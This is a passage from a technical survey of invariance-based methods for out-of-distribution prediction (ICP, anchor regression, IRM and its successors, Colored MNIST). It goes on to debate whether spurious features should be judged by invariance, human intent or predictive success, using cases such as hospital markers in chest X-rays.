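| γ unlimited (causal) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient is the only one of the four whose error does not depend on the shift. It has the largest error when there is no shift, and it becomes the best only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. For shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5, γ = 5 is best. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear systems in general, the anchor regression formula equals the largest expected error over all shifts up to a size set by γ, in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. In this example, γ = 5 covers shifts of up to √5, or about 2.2.

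Choosing γ therefore means deciding how large a shift to prepare for, which cannot be determined from the training data. Anchor regression also gives no protection against shifts in a variable that the training environments never moved, even indirectly.

The basic version of ICP would select no variables in this example. Within each environment the slope of Y on X is 2, but the intercept changes sign with A, so the test rejects {X}. It also rejects the empty set because the average of Y changes between environments. The version for hidden variables would select X, since subtracting 1 × X from Y leaves 2H plus noise, which has the same distribution in both environments. Anchor regression still protects against shifts of the kind seen in training when A acts directly on Y or H, even though nobody can then recover the causal coefficient from these data.

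The worst-case property holds only for interventions on the predictors. In another example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden variable H instead. The true causal coefficient then predicts worse than both ordinary regression and anchor regression with γ = 5, whatever the size of the shift.

### Nonlinear relations and physical test systems

The proof of ICP's guarantee does not use linearity. In the nonlinear version, a subset passes if the distribution of Y given the variables in the subset is the same in all environments. Peters and colleagues suggest fitting a flexible regression to the pooled data and comparing the residuals across environments, which works if the noise is additive. They leave more general tests to others.

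A more flexible, nonlinear test can compare environments only at values that occur in both. If X2 lies between 0 and 1 in one environment and between 5 and 6 in the other, every subset that includes X2 passes automatically. A linear test could extend the line from one range to the other and might reject some of those subsets. Subsets that pass for lack of evidence can only remove variables from the output, so the guarantee still holds, but the nonlinear test may identify fewer variables.

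The easiest place to check whether causal rules are more stable is a system whose causes are already known. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled devices for such tests, which they describe in *The Causal Chambers*. One is a wind tunnel with fans and barometers. The other is a light tunnel with a light source with adjustable red, green and blue levels, two rotating polarizing filters and several light sensors. The physics is well understood, and the researchers checked the main causal links with randomized experiments.

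In one task, linear regressions predicted a light sensor's reading from the other variables in the tunnel. Gamella and colleagues then changed the light source, the sensor settings and the angle of a polarizer. The regression that used only the causal parents, the three colour levels, was the most stable across all the changes. Regressions with additional variables had lower error on data like the training data, but higher error whenever a change affected those variables, directly or indirectly. This pattern, from real sensors with real noise, agrees with the worst-case property. But the researchers supplied the causal parents themselves, so the experiment is evidence about the stability of causal rules, not about ICP's ability to find them.

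Finding causes was difficult in the chambers. Two other algorithms for recovering causal graphs found the strong linear effects of the light source but struggled with the nonlinear effect of the polarizers. A third, designed for time series, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel, although the data matched the settings it was meant for. The wind tunnel also had a hidden common cause, because changes in the air pressure outside it affect all its barometers at once. The builders of the chambers could not eliminate such causes, so it is harder to justify assuming that hospital records or camera-trap photographs have none. Gamella and colleagues point out that success in such small systems may not carry over to larger ones.

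Another task in the light tunnel was to recover the three colour levels from camera images. This is anticausal prediction, meaning predicting a cause from its effects, and the small neural network used for it did worse when the researchers changed the colours, the filters or the camera settings. None of the pixels causes the colour levels, so the correct output of ICP would be the empty set, and the causal rule would be to predict the same average colour for every image. That rule is stable as long as the distribution of colours stays the same, but it cannot tell one colour from another. A useful stable feature for such a task has to combine pixels, but ICP can only choose among variables that are already defined.

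## Invariant risk minimization: learning stable features from raw data

For an image, ICP would have to choose among pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that causal relations hold between the objects in the scene, and the pixels only record them. Words are not much better as variables for text, since what one word contributes depends on the others. The search would also take far too long, because even a 14 by 14 grey image has 196 pixels and therefore 2^196 subsets to test, or about 10^59.

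Screening the variables first, as Peters and colleagues did with the yeast genes, does not solve the problem, because the right subset may not exist. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that ICP fails when every observed variable mixes causes of the label with its effects. Suppose X1 causes the label and X2 is an effect of it, but the instruments record only O1 = X1 + X2 and O2 = X1 − X2. Any subset that includes O1 or O2 then brings in some of X2, although half of O1 + O2 is exactly X1. A method for raw data therefore has to compute new variables, and Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to learn them.

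### The definition and the objective

IRM splits a model into a representation, Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier, w, which turns the features into a prediction. (It is called a classifier even when the label is a number.) The risk in an environment, R_e, is the average loss there. A representation elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if, with that representation fixed, a single classifier minimizes the risk in every environment.

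A representation that encodes only whether the background is green fails this test. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the pictures show cows and half show camels. In both countries 10% of the camel pictures have a green background, but 80% of the cow pictures do in the first country and 90% in the second. A picture without a green background then has an 18% chance of showing a cow in the first country and a 10% chance in the second. The best classifier outputs a different number in each country, so no single classifier is best in both.

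The same reasoning works in general. With squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best prediction for a feature value h is the average label of the inputs that have that value. One classifier is therefore best in all environments exactly when, for every h, E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment where h occurs. This is the definition of an invariant feature from the first section, except that the method now learns the feature. The condition does not restrict the noise, so X1 in the running example satisfies it, although ICP rejected X1.

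The invariance condition applies only to values of Φ that environments share, which is a weakness. If Φ takes entirely different values in different environments, there is nothing to compare, so Φ passes automatically.

A representation that ignores the input also passes, as long as the average label is the same everywhere. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate model among those that pass:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
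subject to: w has the lowest risk on top of Φ in every training environment.

Here w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w, and the sum runs over the training environments.

### From the objective to IRMv1

Training a neural network directly on this objective is impractical because every update changes Φ, and checking each new Φ requires finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive an approximation, IRMv1, in three steps.

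They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty, so the quantity to minimize becomes

Σ_e [ R_e(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e) ],

where D is zero when w is the best classifier in environment e and positive otherwise. This gives up exact invariance, because a model may now accept some penalty in return for a lower risk. It also adds a number, λ, that somebody has to choose. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that there is no known principled way to choose it, although the results often depend on it.

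The obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier, but minimizing it can lead away from the invariant solution. In the running example with s = 10, let the representation be the pair (X1, cX2), and let w use only the first element. At c = 0 the representation contains only X1 and the distance is 0. At c = 0.1 the distance jumps to 83, because the best classifier multiplies the small second element by a large number to recover X2. The distance then falls to 1.7 at c = 1 and 0.83 at c = 10, so gradient descent would keep increasing c instead of reducing it to 0.

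Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far w is from satisfying the least-squares equations, which hold exactly at the best linear classifier:

D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

In the example, this equals 100c², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0. The new penalty assumes a linear classifier. It is also not convex in Φ, so training may end in a poor local minimum.

The next step is to fix the classifier w so that only Φ can change. Otherwise, halving every feature and doubling w would leave all predictions unchanged but cut this penalty to a quarter, so a model could drive the penalty toward zero without becoming any more invariant. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that fixing w to the single number 1.0 is enough. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) explains that, for a one-dimensional feature, a non-zero multiplier can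 always be moved into Φ, which leaves a classifier of 1 and makes Φ output the prediction itself.

The last move uses the fact that the least-squares expression is, up to a factor of 2, the derivative of the risk with respect to w. The derivative exists for other losses too, and this gives IRMv1:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1.0‖² ] over Φ.

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the model's predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in environment e. The penalty is zero when no such rescaling would reduce the error in any environment.

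The scalar test is much weaker than the original one. For squared error, it requires only that E[(Φ − Y)Φ] = 0, so predictions that are too high at one value can offset predictions that are too low at another. The original definition prevents this by comparing the average label at each feature value separately. Kamath and colleagues prove that every invariant predictor passes the scalar test, but that some non-invariant predictors do too, even in very simple problems. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) calls this fragility under restricted classifiers the fundamental design flaw of IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues already knew of one such predictor, which always outputs zero although the average label is not zero, and noted that the risk term would discard it. They left open whether there are others that neither the risk term nor the penalty would discard.

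The scalar test does work in the running example. The stable rule, which predicts X1, has a derivative of zero in both training environments. The pooled rule, with weights of 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2, has a derivative of +0.59 at s = 10 and −0.59 at s = 20, so its predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. Among all weighted sums of X1 and X2, only the stable rule and the rule that always predicts zero have no penalty in either environment. The risk term favours the stable rule, whose errors in the two environments add up to 30, compared with 60 for the zero rule.

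Here too, using a penalty instead of a constraint leaves some weight on X2. The pooled rule's errors add up to only 1.9, so λ has to be large before the penalty outweighs that advantage. Even at λ = 10,000, the best rule is roughly 0.98 X1 + 0.12 X2, with a total of about 25, compared with 30 for the stable rule. If the instrument behind X2 then sticks at 100, that rule's error at s = 10 is about 143, far below the pooled rule's 8,808 but well above the stable rule's 10. Making λ ten times larger only about halves the weight on X2.

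During training, a derivative estimated from a small random batch is noisy, so squaring it would overstate the penalty on average. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply estimates from two separate batches of the same environment, which gives the right value on average.

### The linear theorem

For linear models, Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper connects invariance in the training environments, which is all the definition covers, to good prediction in other environments. It assumes that Y is a weighted sum of hidden variables Z1 plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of Z1. Other hidden variables Z2, such as effects of Y, may depend on Z1 and the noise in any way, and differently in each environment. The model's input consists of d linear mixtures of Z1 and Z2, from which some linear formula can recover Z1.

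The representation is a d × d matrix of rank r, so it keeps r independent features. If the training environments are in what Arjovsky and colleagues call linear general position, the representation elicits an invariant predictor in the training environments if and only if it does so in every environment of this kind. The resulting predictor uses only Z1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the predictor differs from the correct one. In each environment the difference gives a vector, and the least-squares equations hold only if the matrix Φ maps that vector to zero. A matrix of rank r can map at most d − r independent directions to zero. But general position means that, for any difference, the vectors from the training environments span more than d − r independent directions.

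The theorem also requires more than d − r + d/r environments. With ten inputs, that means 20 environments for one feature and 8 for five features. A linear model that reduces a 14 by 14 image to one feature needs 392. The theorem can require more environments than necessary. It requires four for the running example, where two were enough. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that if the input covariances are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, that many environments will have the required variety with probability one. But a division of data into environments is not a random draw of this kind. Two random halves of one dataset, for example, have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing about stability.

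Compared with the guarantee for ICP, the theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph, particular kinds of intervention or direct measurements of the causes. It does require linearity, which can matter. For example, if Y = X² and X is Gaussian with mean zero, the only invariant linear rule ignores X, even though X is the sole cause of Y.

IRM's guarantee for linear models has no counterpart for neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to prove one and could not. Lu and colleagues obtained a guarantee for nonlinear models with a different method, which first recovers the hidden variables and then picks out the direct causes of the label. Their guarantee requires assumptions about the distribution of the hidden variables given the label and the environment, and it rules out unobserved common causes. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that IRM can fail even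 in linear settings when there are too few environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 in simulations close to the theorem's setting, with ten causes of the label, ten effects of it, and three training environments of 1,000 samples each. Across eight variants, some with mixed observations or a hidden common cause, IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or ICP. ICP discarded most of the variables, so it rarely gave weight to an effect but missed many causes.

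### Why matching the features fails

Many older domain adaptation methods, which prepare a model for a new setting, learn features whose distribution is the same in every environment. IRM lets the distribution of the features vary and requires only that their relation to the label stay the same.

The difference matters in the running example, where X1 has a variance of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A method that matches distributions cannot use X1 or any weighted sum of X1 and X2, because their variances grow with s. It can use the feature "X1 is positive", which is true half the time in both environments. But the average of Y when X1 is positive is 2.5 in the first environment and 3.6 in the second, so this feature is not stable even though its distribution matches.

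A later version of the idea matches the distribution of the features separately for each value of the label. In the example, it would wrongly keep X2, the effect of Y, and drop X1, the cause. Given Y, X2 has mean Y and variance 1 whatever s is, so its distribution is the same in both environments. The variance of X1 given Y is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other.

Matching features across environments can also fail when only the frequency of the labels changes. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a case where half of the examples belong to class 1 in the old environment and 90% do in the new one. A model with matched features predicts class 1 equally often in both, so if it is accurate in the old environment, it predicts class 1 for only half of the new examples and can be right on at most 60% of them. (Arjovsky and colleagues give the limit as 20%, which appears to be an error.) A model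 trained in the ordinary way on the old environment would have worked well in the new one.

### Colored MNIST

The experiment that made IRM known uses the MNIST digits in an artificial setting. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, and the recipe has three steps:

- Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
- Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
- Colour the image red or green according to the final label, then flip the colour with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

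The shape of the digit therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The colour agrees with it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The label noise is essential because without it the digit would predict the label perfectly, and ordinary training could reach zero error in every environment by recognizing the digit. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that IRM is of little use in such cases, and they suspect that many tasks with human-annotated labels come close to this.

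Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks and averaged the accuracy over ten runs:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM learned mainly the colour. The IRM model's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher in the test, where it came within about 6 points of a model trained without colour. The IRM model was not fully invariant, particularly for its most confident predictions, where there were few examples for estimating the differences between environments.

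Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two bits, the digit class and the colour, so that the ideal solutions can be written down. With labels of −1 and +1 and squared error, ERM predicts 0.89 when the digit and the colour both indicate +1. When they disagree, it predicts 0.31 in the direction of the colour. In the test environment it is wrong 90% of the time. IRM ignores the colour and predicts 0.5 or −0.5 according to the digit. These are the average labels for the two digit classes in every environment, because the digit matches the label three times out of four. On this version of the task, the scalar test selects the same rule as the full definition.

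Kamath and colleagues report that the figure of 66.9% depended on using test results to choose settings. The 2019 experiment tried random settings for IRMv1, including λ, and kept those with the best minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. Nobody can choose settings this way for an environment they have not yet seen. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM in most runs. But choosing among the runs by their results on the training environments would have selected a model that did notably worse in the test than always predicting zero.

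*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) reports a similar result using DomainBed, a test suite that chooses settings without looking at the test environment. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, it reports 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM. So the 2019 experiment shows that a network trained with IRMv1 can learn to ignore a strong but unstable feature on tiny images with two training environments, but it does not show that anyone could have found that network from the training environments alone.

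### Later objectives

Several later methods keep the aim of IRM and change the quantity that has to agree across environments, or the way of enforcing it.

Risk extrapolation, or REx, compares the environments' errors directly. Its simpler version, V-REx, minimizes the sum of the environments' risks plus β times their variance, where β weights the penalty as λ does in IRM. This works on Colored MNIST because a model that uses the digit is wrong equally often in both training environments, whereas a model that uses the colour is wrong 20% of the time in one and 10% in the other. V-REx scored 68.7% in the test environment, also with settings chosen on the test set. REx can help when the mix of inputs changes between environments, a change that IRM ignores. In versions of Colored MNIST with a strongly uneven mix, V-REx beat random guessing with 2% to 24% of the settings tried, and IRM with none.

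REx depends on the environments being equally hard. In the running example, the stable rule's errors are 10 and 20, and the pooled rule's are 0.92 and 0.96. The pooled rule has the lower total and the smaller variance, so its V-REx objective is lower at any value of β.

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, remove the restriction to a scalar classifier. They give each environment its own classifier and make every prediction with the average of these classifiers. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment. At equilibrium, changing one classifier alone cannot lower its environment's risk. Since a large enough change to any one classifier can turn the average into any other classifier, the average must already be optimal in every environment, which is the definition of an invariant predictor. The proof covers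 many kinds of nonlinear classifier, including ReLU networks of any depth. In the experiments, the method was about as accurate as IRMv1 or better, and its results varied less between runs. The proof does not cover unseen environments except in the linear case.

A third line of work changes the form of the penalty. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, show that the IRMv1 penalty is a kind of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes that is also used to remove noise from images. Here it measures how much the risk changes as the classifier varies. Lai and Wang replace IRMv1's average of squared slopes with an average of absolute slopes, which preserves sharp edges better in image processing. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, also let training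 determine the penalty's weight, λ. One set of parameters is trained to raise the penalty while the model is trained to lower the total loss, so a single λ need not be fixed in advance. They report better results than the 2024 version in most of their tests.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, add weights for difficult examples within each environment and use the same weights in the risk and the penalty. In their hardest synthetic test, worst-group accuracy was 68.4%, against 60.5% when they used the weights only in the risk. They still compute the penalty with a scalar classifier fixed at 1, so it checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help.

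The right objective depends on what the environments represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends minimizing the risk of the worst group if the environments are subpopulations whose shares may change. It recommends an invariance objective if they are interventions that alter incidental correlations but leave a causal rule in place. The training data do not determine which case applies. In the running example, they look the same whether or not the instrument behind X2 will later break.

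## The rival standards: human judgement and predictive success

Several rules often fit the training data equally well, leaving open which one a model ought to learn. Defenders of the invariance standard decide by comparing environments. Defenders of human judgement think people already decided when they set the task. Defenders of predictive success think the choice matters only if the rules will give different results in use.

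### The intended solution

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing once position no longer predicted category, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

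At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have inferred from its training data which rule they wanted. They call that rule the intended solution. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails on different data that the intended solution can handle.

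The argument for human judgement starts from the fact that nothing in the pictures makes shape the right feature. If the task had been to report which diagonal the object lies on, position would have been the right feature and shape the shortcut. Comparing environments doesn't avoid this problem. Moving the objects rules out position and varying their size rules out pixel counting, but distorting their outlines would rule out shape. People run the first two tests and not the third because they already know that shape is what matters.

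This standard has weaknesses that its own defenders admit. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations. For complex problems, people usually cannot write down the intended solution, which is why they turn to machine learning. They have to convey it through examples, which other rules may also fit. The intended solution is also not always the rule a person would use. In medicine, the aim may be to do better than people. Someone who wants to find tumours earlier than radiologists do may have no particular method in mind, in which case a feature can be wrong only if it gives bad results.

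It is also unclear whose perception would serve as the human standard. Bell and Wang note that most psychological research draws its participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that some key findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere.

Human judgement can be made precise. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. The analyst specifies this quantity, Z, which might be the cuisine mentioned in a restaurant review. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if changing Z and nothing else would leave its output the same. For example, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not change the predicted sentiment. This test compares two versions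 of one input, whereas invariance across environments compares two sets of data.

Nobody observes both versions of a real review, so Veitch and colleagues work out what such a predictor would look like in ordinary data. The answer depends on which way causation runs:

- If the label causes the text, as when a critic's opinion of a film shapes the review, predictions must be independent of Z among reviews with the same label.
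- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful, and Z and the label also share a hidden cause, predictions must be independent of Z overall.

These conditions usually conflict. Suppose 60% of comedies and 30% of horror films get good ratings. A perfect predictor meets the condition for opinions that cause text, because it treats films with the same rating alike. It violates the other condition, because it predicts a good rating twice as often for comedies as for horror films. An analyst who has decided that genre shouldn't matter therefore still needs to know something about causes before training a model. Veitch and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the counterfactually invariant predictor that does best on the training data also does best among such predictors wherever the causal structure and the overall frequency of the labels stay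 the same. In those cases human judgement and the invariance standard largely agree.

### Features that are stable and still unacceptable

The two standards disagree about features that predict the label everywhere but people refuse to use. Bell and Wang give the example of systems that detect abusive comments. Many minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so whether a comment mentions such a group is a stable predictor of abuse. A system that relies on this will also flag harmless comments, and researchers have found that detection systems often rate neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic.

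A defender of invariance has a fairly good reply to this example. On a forum where members of the group talk to each other, mentions of the group probably don't predict abuse well, so the relation would have failed the invariance test if that forum had been among the environments.

The reply doesn't work for a protected trait that predicts the label in every environment. Amazon trained a hiring tool on past hiring decisions, and the tool came to prefer men. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, removing the applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of all-women colleges. If every employer in such a dataset had favoured men to the same degree, gender would be an invariant feature, since the label records the employers' decisions. Adding more employers of the same kind would not change this.

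The defender can answer that the standard concerns prediction and that fairness is a separate matter. That position is coherent, but the defender can then no longer claim to say which features are good without consulting people. Counterfactual invariance handles the case directly, because the analyst can name gender as Z. Veitch and colleagues note that their condition is then the same as the existing definition of counterfactual fairness. They leave open whether that definition is ethically right.

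### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Bell and Wang studied which of these concerns researchers have in mind when they call a correlation spurious. They searched an index of research papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and freely available text. They screened a random sample of 200, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Each author read and coded these 65 papers independently, and the two then compared their readings and agreed on a list of codes. They and a research assistant then applied the list to the remaining papers, which added 222 papers to the review.

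| Reason for objecting to a correlation | Papers | Share of the 287 papers |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalize to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal, by a formal definition | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper could give several reasons. Most authors never define the term, so Bell and Wang often had to infer the reason from how a paper motivates its method. They settled the first codes by discussion, and other readers might code the papers differently. The search terms also miss papers that describe the same problem as "dataset bias". The counts describe what researchers write, which may differ from how they decide in practice.

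The survey partly supports the invariance standard, since generalization is the most common concern. But researchers rarely say which conditions a correlation should generalize to. Bell and Wang argue that no correlation holds under every possible distribution, so requiring correlations to generalize without limits would make all of them spurious. Relevance also depends on the task. Their example is a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, from the ImageNet image collection. Because the label is "tench", only the fish counts as relevant, although the person is just as much a part of the picture.

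### Four complaints about one marker

Bell and Wang illustrate the four concerns with a chest X-ray model. The data come from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, who used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Technicians there place a small metal token near the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style and position of the token vary by hospital. A network that relied on the token to predict pneumonia would invite four complaints:

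- The token has nothing to do with the lungs.
- Its relation to pneumonia won't hold at other hospitals.
- A doctor would not diagnose pneumonia from it.
- Patients could suffer from a wrong diagnosis.

Zech and colleagues found the token with a separate network, which they had trained to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Geirhos and colleagues and Bell and Wang both describe the token, slightly inaccurately, as something the pneumonia model had learned to detect. The hospital network was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two larger sources. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty, so hiding the token would not have solved the problem.

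The evidence that the pneumonia models used the hospital an X-ray came from comes from another experiment. Zech and colleagues scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. They built training sets with equal numbers of patients from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rate was 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 on new data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise, since only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, but the fall is large.

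The four complaints do not always go together. If a hospital group used the model only at Mount Sinai and the NIH, the complaint about other hospitals would no longer apply, but the token would still be irrelevant to the lungs. Equalizing pneumonia rates between hospitals removes the predictive benefit of identifying the hospital, and nobody has to specify what a doctor would look at. Harm to patients depends partly on how doctors use the output.

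Another example from Zech and colleagues counts against the invariance standard. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so tubes often appear in X-rays labeled as showing the condition. That relation may well hold in every hospital. Yet a model that looks for tubes could miss the emergency department patients who most need a diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet. The tube would be unstable only if "before treatment" were treated as an environment, and people would think to do that only if they already knew what the model was for.

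### The case for predictive success

If a model is used on data from the same distribution as its training data, then with enough data the best prediction from all the features is at least as accurate as the best prediction from some of them. In the example with X1 and X2, discarding a feature made the error eleven times as large. On this view, it doesn't matter whether people approve of a feature, or whether it would remain predictive after some change that never happens.

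In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) study models with so many parameters that many different settings fit the training data perfectly. They prove for linear regression that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even on a balanced dataset, where the feature seems uninformative because each label occurs equally often with each of its values. Removing it can also affect some groups more than others and leave the model more susceptible to other spurious features. They report that these results also hold for nonlinear models on comments and photographs of faces.

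Removing a feature that does not appear in the label's equation can make predictions worse. Suppose the label is 2u + v, and the only training example has u = 1 and v = 0, so its label is 2. A third feature, s = u + v, is not in the equation. Many weightings of the features fit this example; suppose training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. With s included, the weights on u, v and s are 1, 0 and 1. For a new case with u = 0 and v = 1, the model predicts 1, which is correct. Without s, all the weight goes on u and the prediction is 0. Including s helped because it carried some information about v that the training example lacked. If s were u − v instead, including it would make the prediction worse, at −1. Removing such a feature can therefore help or hurt, depending on how it relates to the others.

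The case for predictive success relies on a weak assumption, that a model will be used in conditions like those it was trained in. Average scores can hide this problem. Zech and colleagues trained a model on the original data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and it scored 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861, because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. Within each hospital the model scored 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as models trained at that hospital alone, so the higher score on the mixed test set would have meant almost no benefit to a doctor at either one.

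More recent work on large datasets supports the same conclusion. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi and other researchers at MIT found that the model with the best average score could be the worst model for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. A defender of predictive success can answer that the researchers should have tested on data from the new setting and looked at each group separately. That is good advice for anyone who has such data, but without them, predictive success gives no way to choose between two models that do equally well on the data at hand.

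### Re-fitting the unstable features

There may be an alternative to discarding an unstable feature or trusting it. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) propose keeping such features and relearning how they relate to the label in each new environment. Their method needs only unlabeled examples from the new environment, because it uses predictions from the stable feature as labels.

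Colored MNIST shows how this works, since the shape agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere and the colour only 10% of the time in the test environment. Take red to be the colour that went with label 1 in training. The method goes through three steps, simplified here by using yes-or-no guesses where Eastwood and colleagues use probabilities:

1. Guess each test image's label from its shape.
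2. Count how often the guess is 1 among the red images. Only 10% of them really have label 1, so the guess is 1 for 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90%, or 30% of them.
3. Correct for the teacher's known error rate. If a guess is right 75% of the time and comes out as 1 for 30% of the red images, then 10% of the red images must have label 1.

Among examples with a given value of the unstable feature, q is the share of guesses equal to 1, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of the guesses on classes 0 and 1. The true share of 1s among those examples is (q + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1). The accuracies are known without test labels because the relation between shape and label is stable.

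The final prediction combines both features by multiplying their odds, adjusted for how common each label is. For a red image whose shape suggests label 1, the shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for label 1 and the colour gives 9 to 1 against it, so the combined odds are 3 to 1 against. The model now uses the colour in reverse and is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the best shape-only model.

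Eastwood and colleagues prove that, given enough unlabeled data, the method finds the best possible classifier for the new environment under three conditions. The stable feature's relationship to the label must stay the same in the new environment, the feature must carry some information about the label there, and it must be independent of the unstable feature among examples with the same label. In principle the stable feature can be a weak predictor, but the method then needs more data.

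The independence condition matters because, without it, unlabeled data cannot always show how a feature relates to the label. Suppose the features are two fair coins. In one world the label is 1 when both coins land heads, and in another it is 1 when the first lands heads and the second tails. Unlabeled tosses look identical in both worlds, and the first coin has the same relation to the label, but heads on the second coin makes a label of 1 more likely in the first world and less likely in the second.

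The teacher's confidence must also be accurate. If the method used a wrong figure of 90% for the shape's accuracy, it would estimate that 25% of the red images had label 1. The odds from the shape would then outweigh those from the colour, and accuracy would return to 75%.

In a synthetic test much like this example, re-fitting raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.2%, while ERM got 9.9%. In another, which violates the independence condition, it still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, re-fitting added only two to three points in each style. On sketches it raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%, compared with 65.4% for ERM, but the reported uncertainty was about as large as the gain from re-fitting. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images, all the methods did about equally well once properly tuned.

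This proposal agrees with the defenders of predictive success that an unstable feature is worth keeping, but it needs a stable feature to learn from. It can't help someone predict the first case in a new environment, before any others have arrived. It also doesn't answer the objection about protected traits, because if gender predicted past hiring decisions differently in each company, a re-fitted model would learn each company's bias.

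### Good for a purpose, under stated conditions

A middle view is that a feature is good or bad only for some purpose and over some range of conditions, and that anyone who calls it good or bad should name both. Veitch and colleagues take this position when they say that each analyst must judge whether a dependence is spurious for a particular use. Using a film's genre to predict its rating may be reasonable for one application and not for another. Bell and Wang similarly describe spuriousness as a relation between the data and a researcher's expectations. Woodward's remark that invariance is incomplete without a list of changes already requires naming the range of conditions, though not the purpose.

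On the middle view, the chest tube is a good feature for sorting an archive of old X-rays but a bad one for finding untreated patients. A hospital's pneumonia rate helps planners decide where to send staff, but it doesn't help a doctor compare two patients in the same ward.

The view may permit too much, since almost any feature is good for something. It constrains people only if they state the purpose and conditions before they see which features the model uses. It also gives no guidance when the conditions are unknown, which is when a general standard would be most useful.

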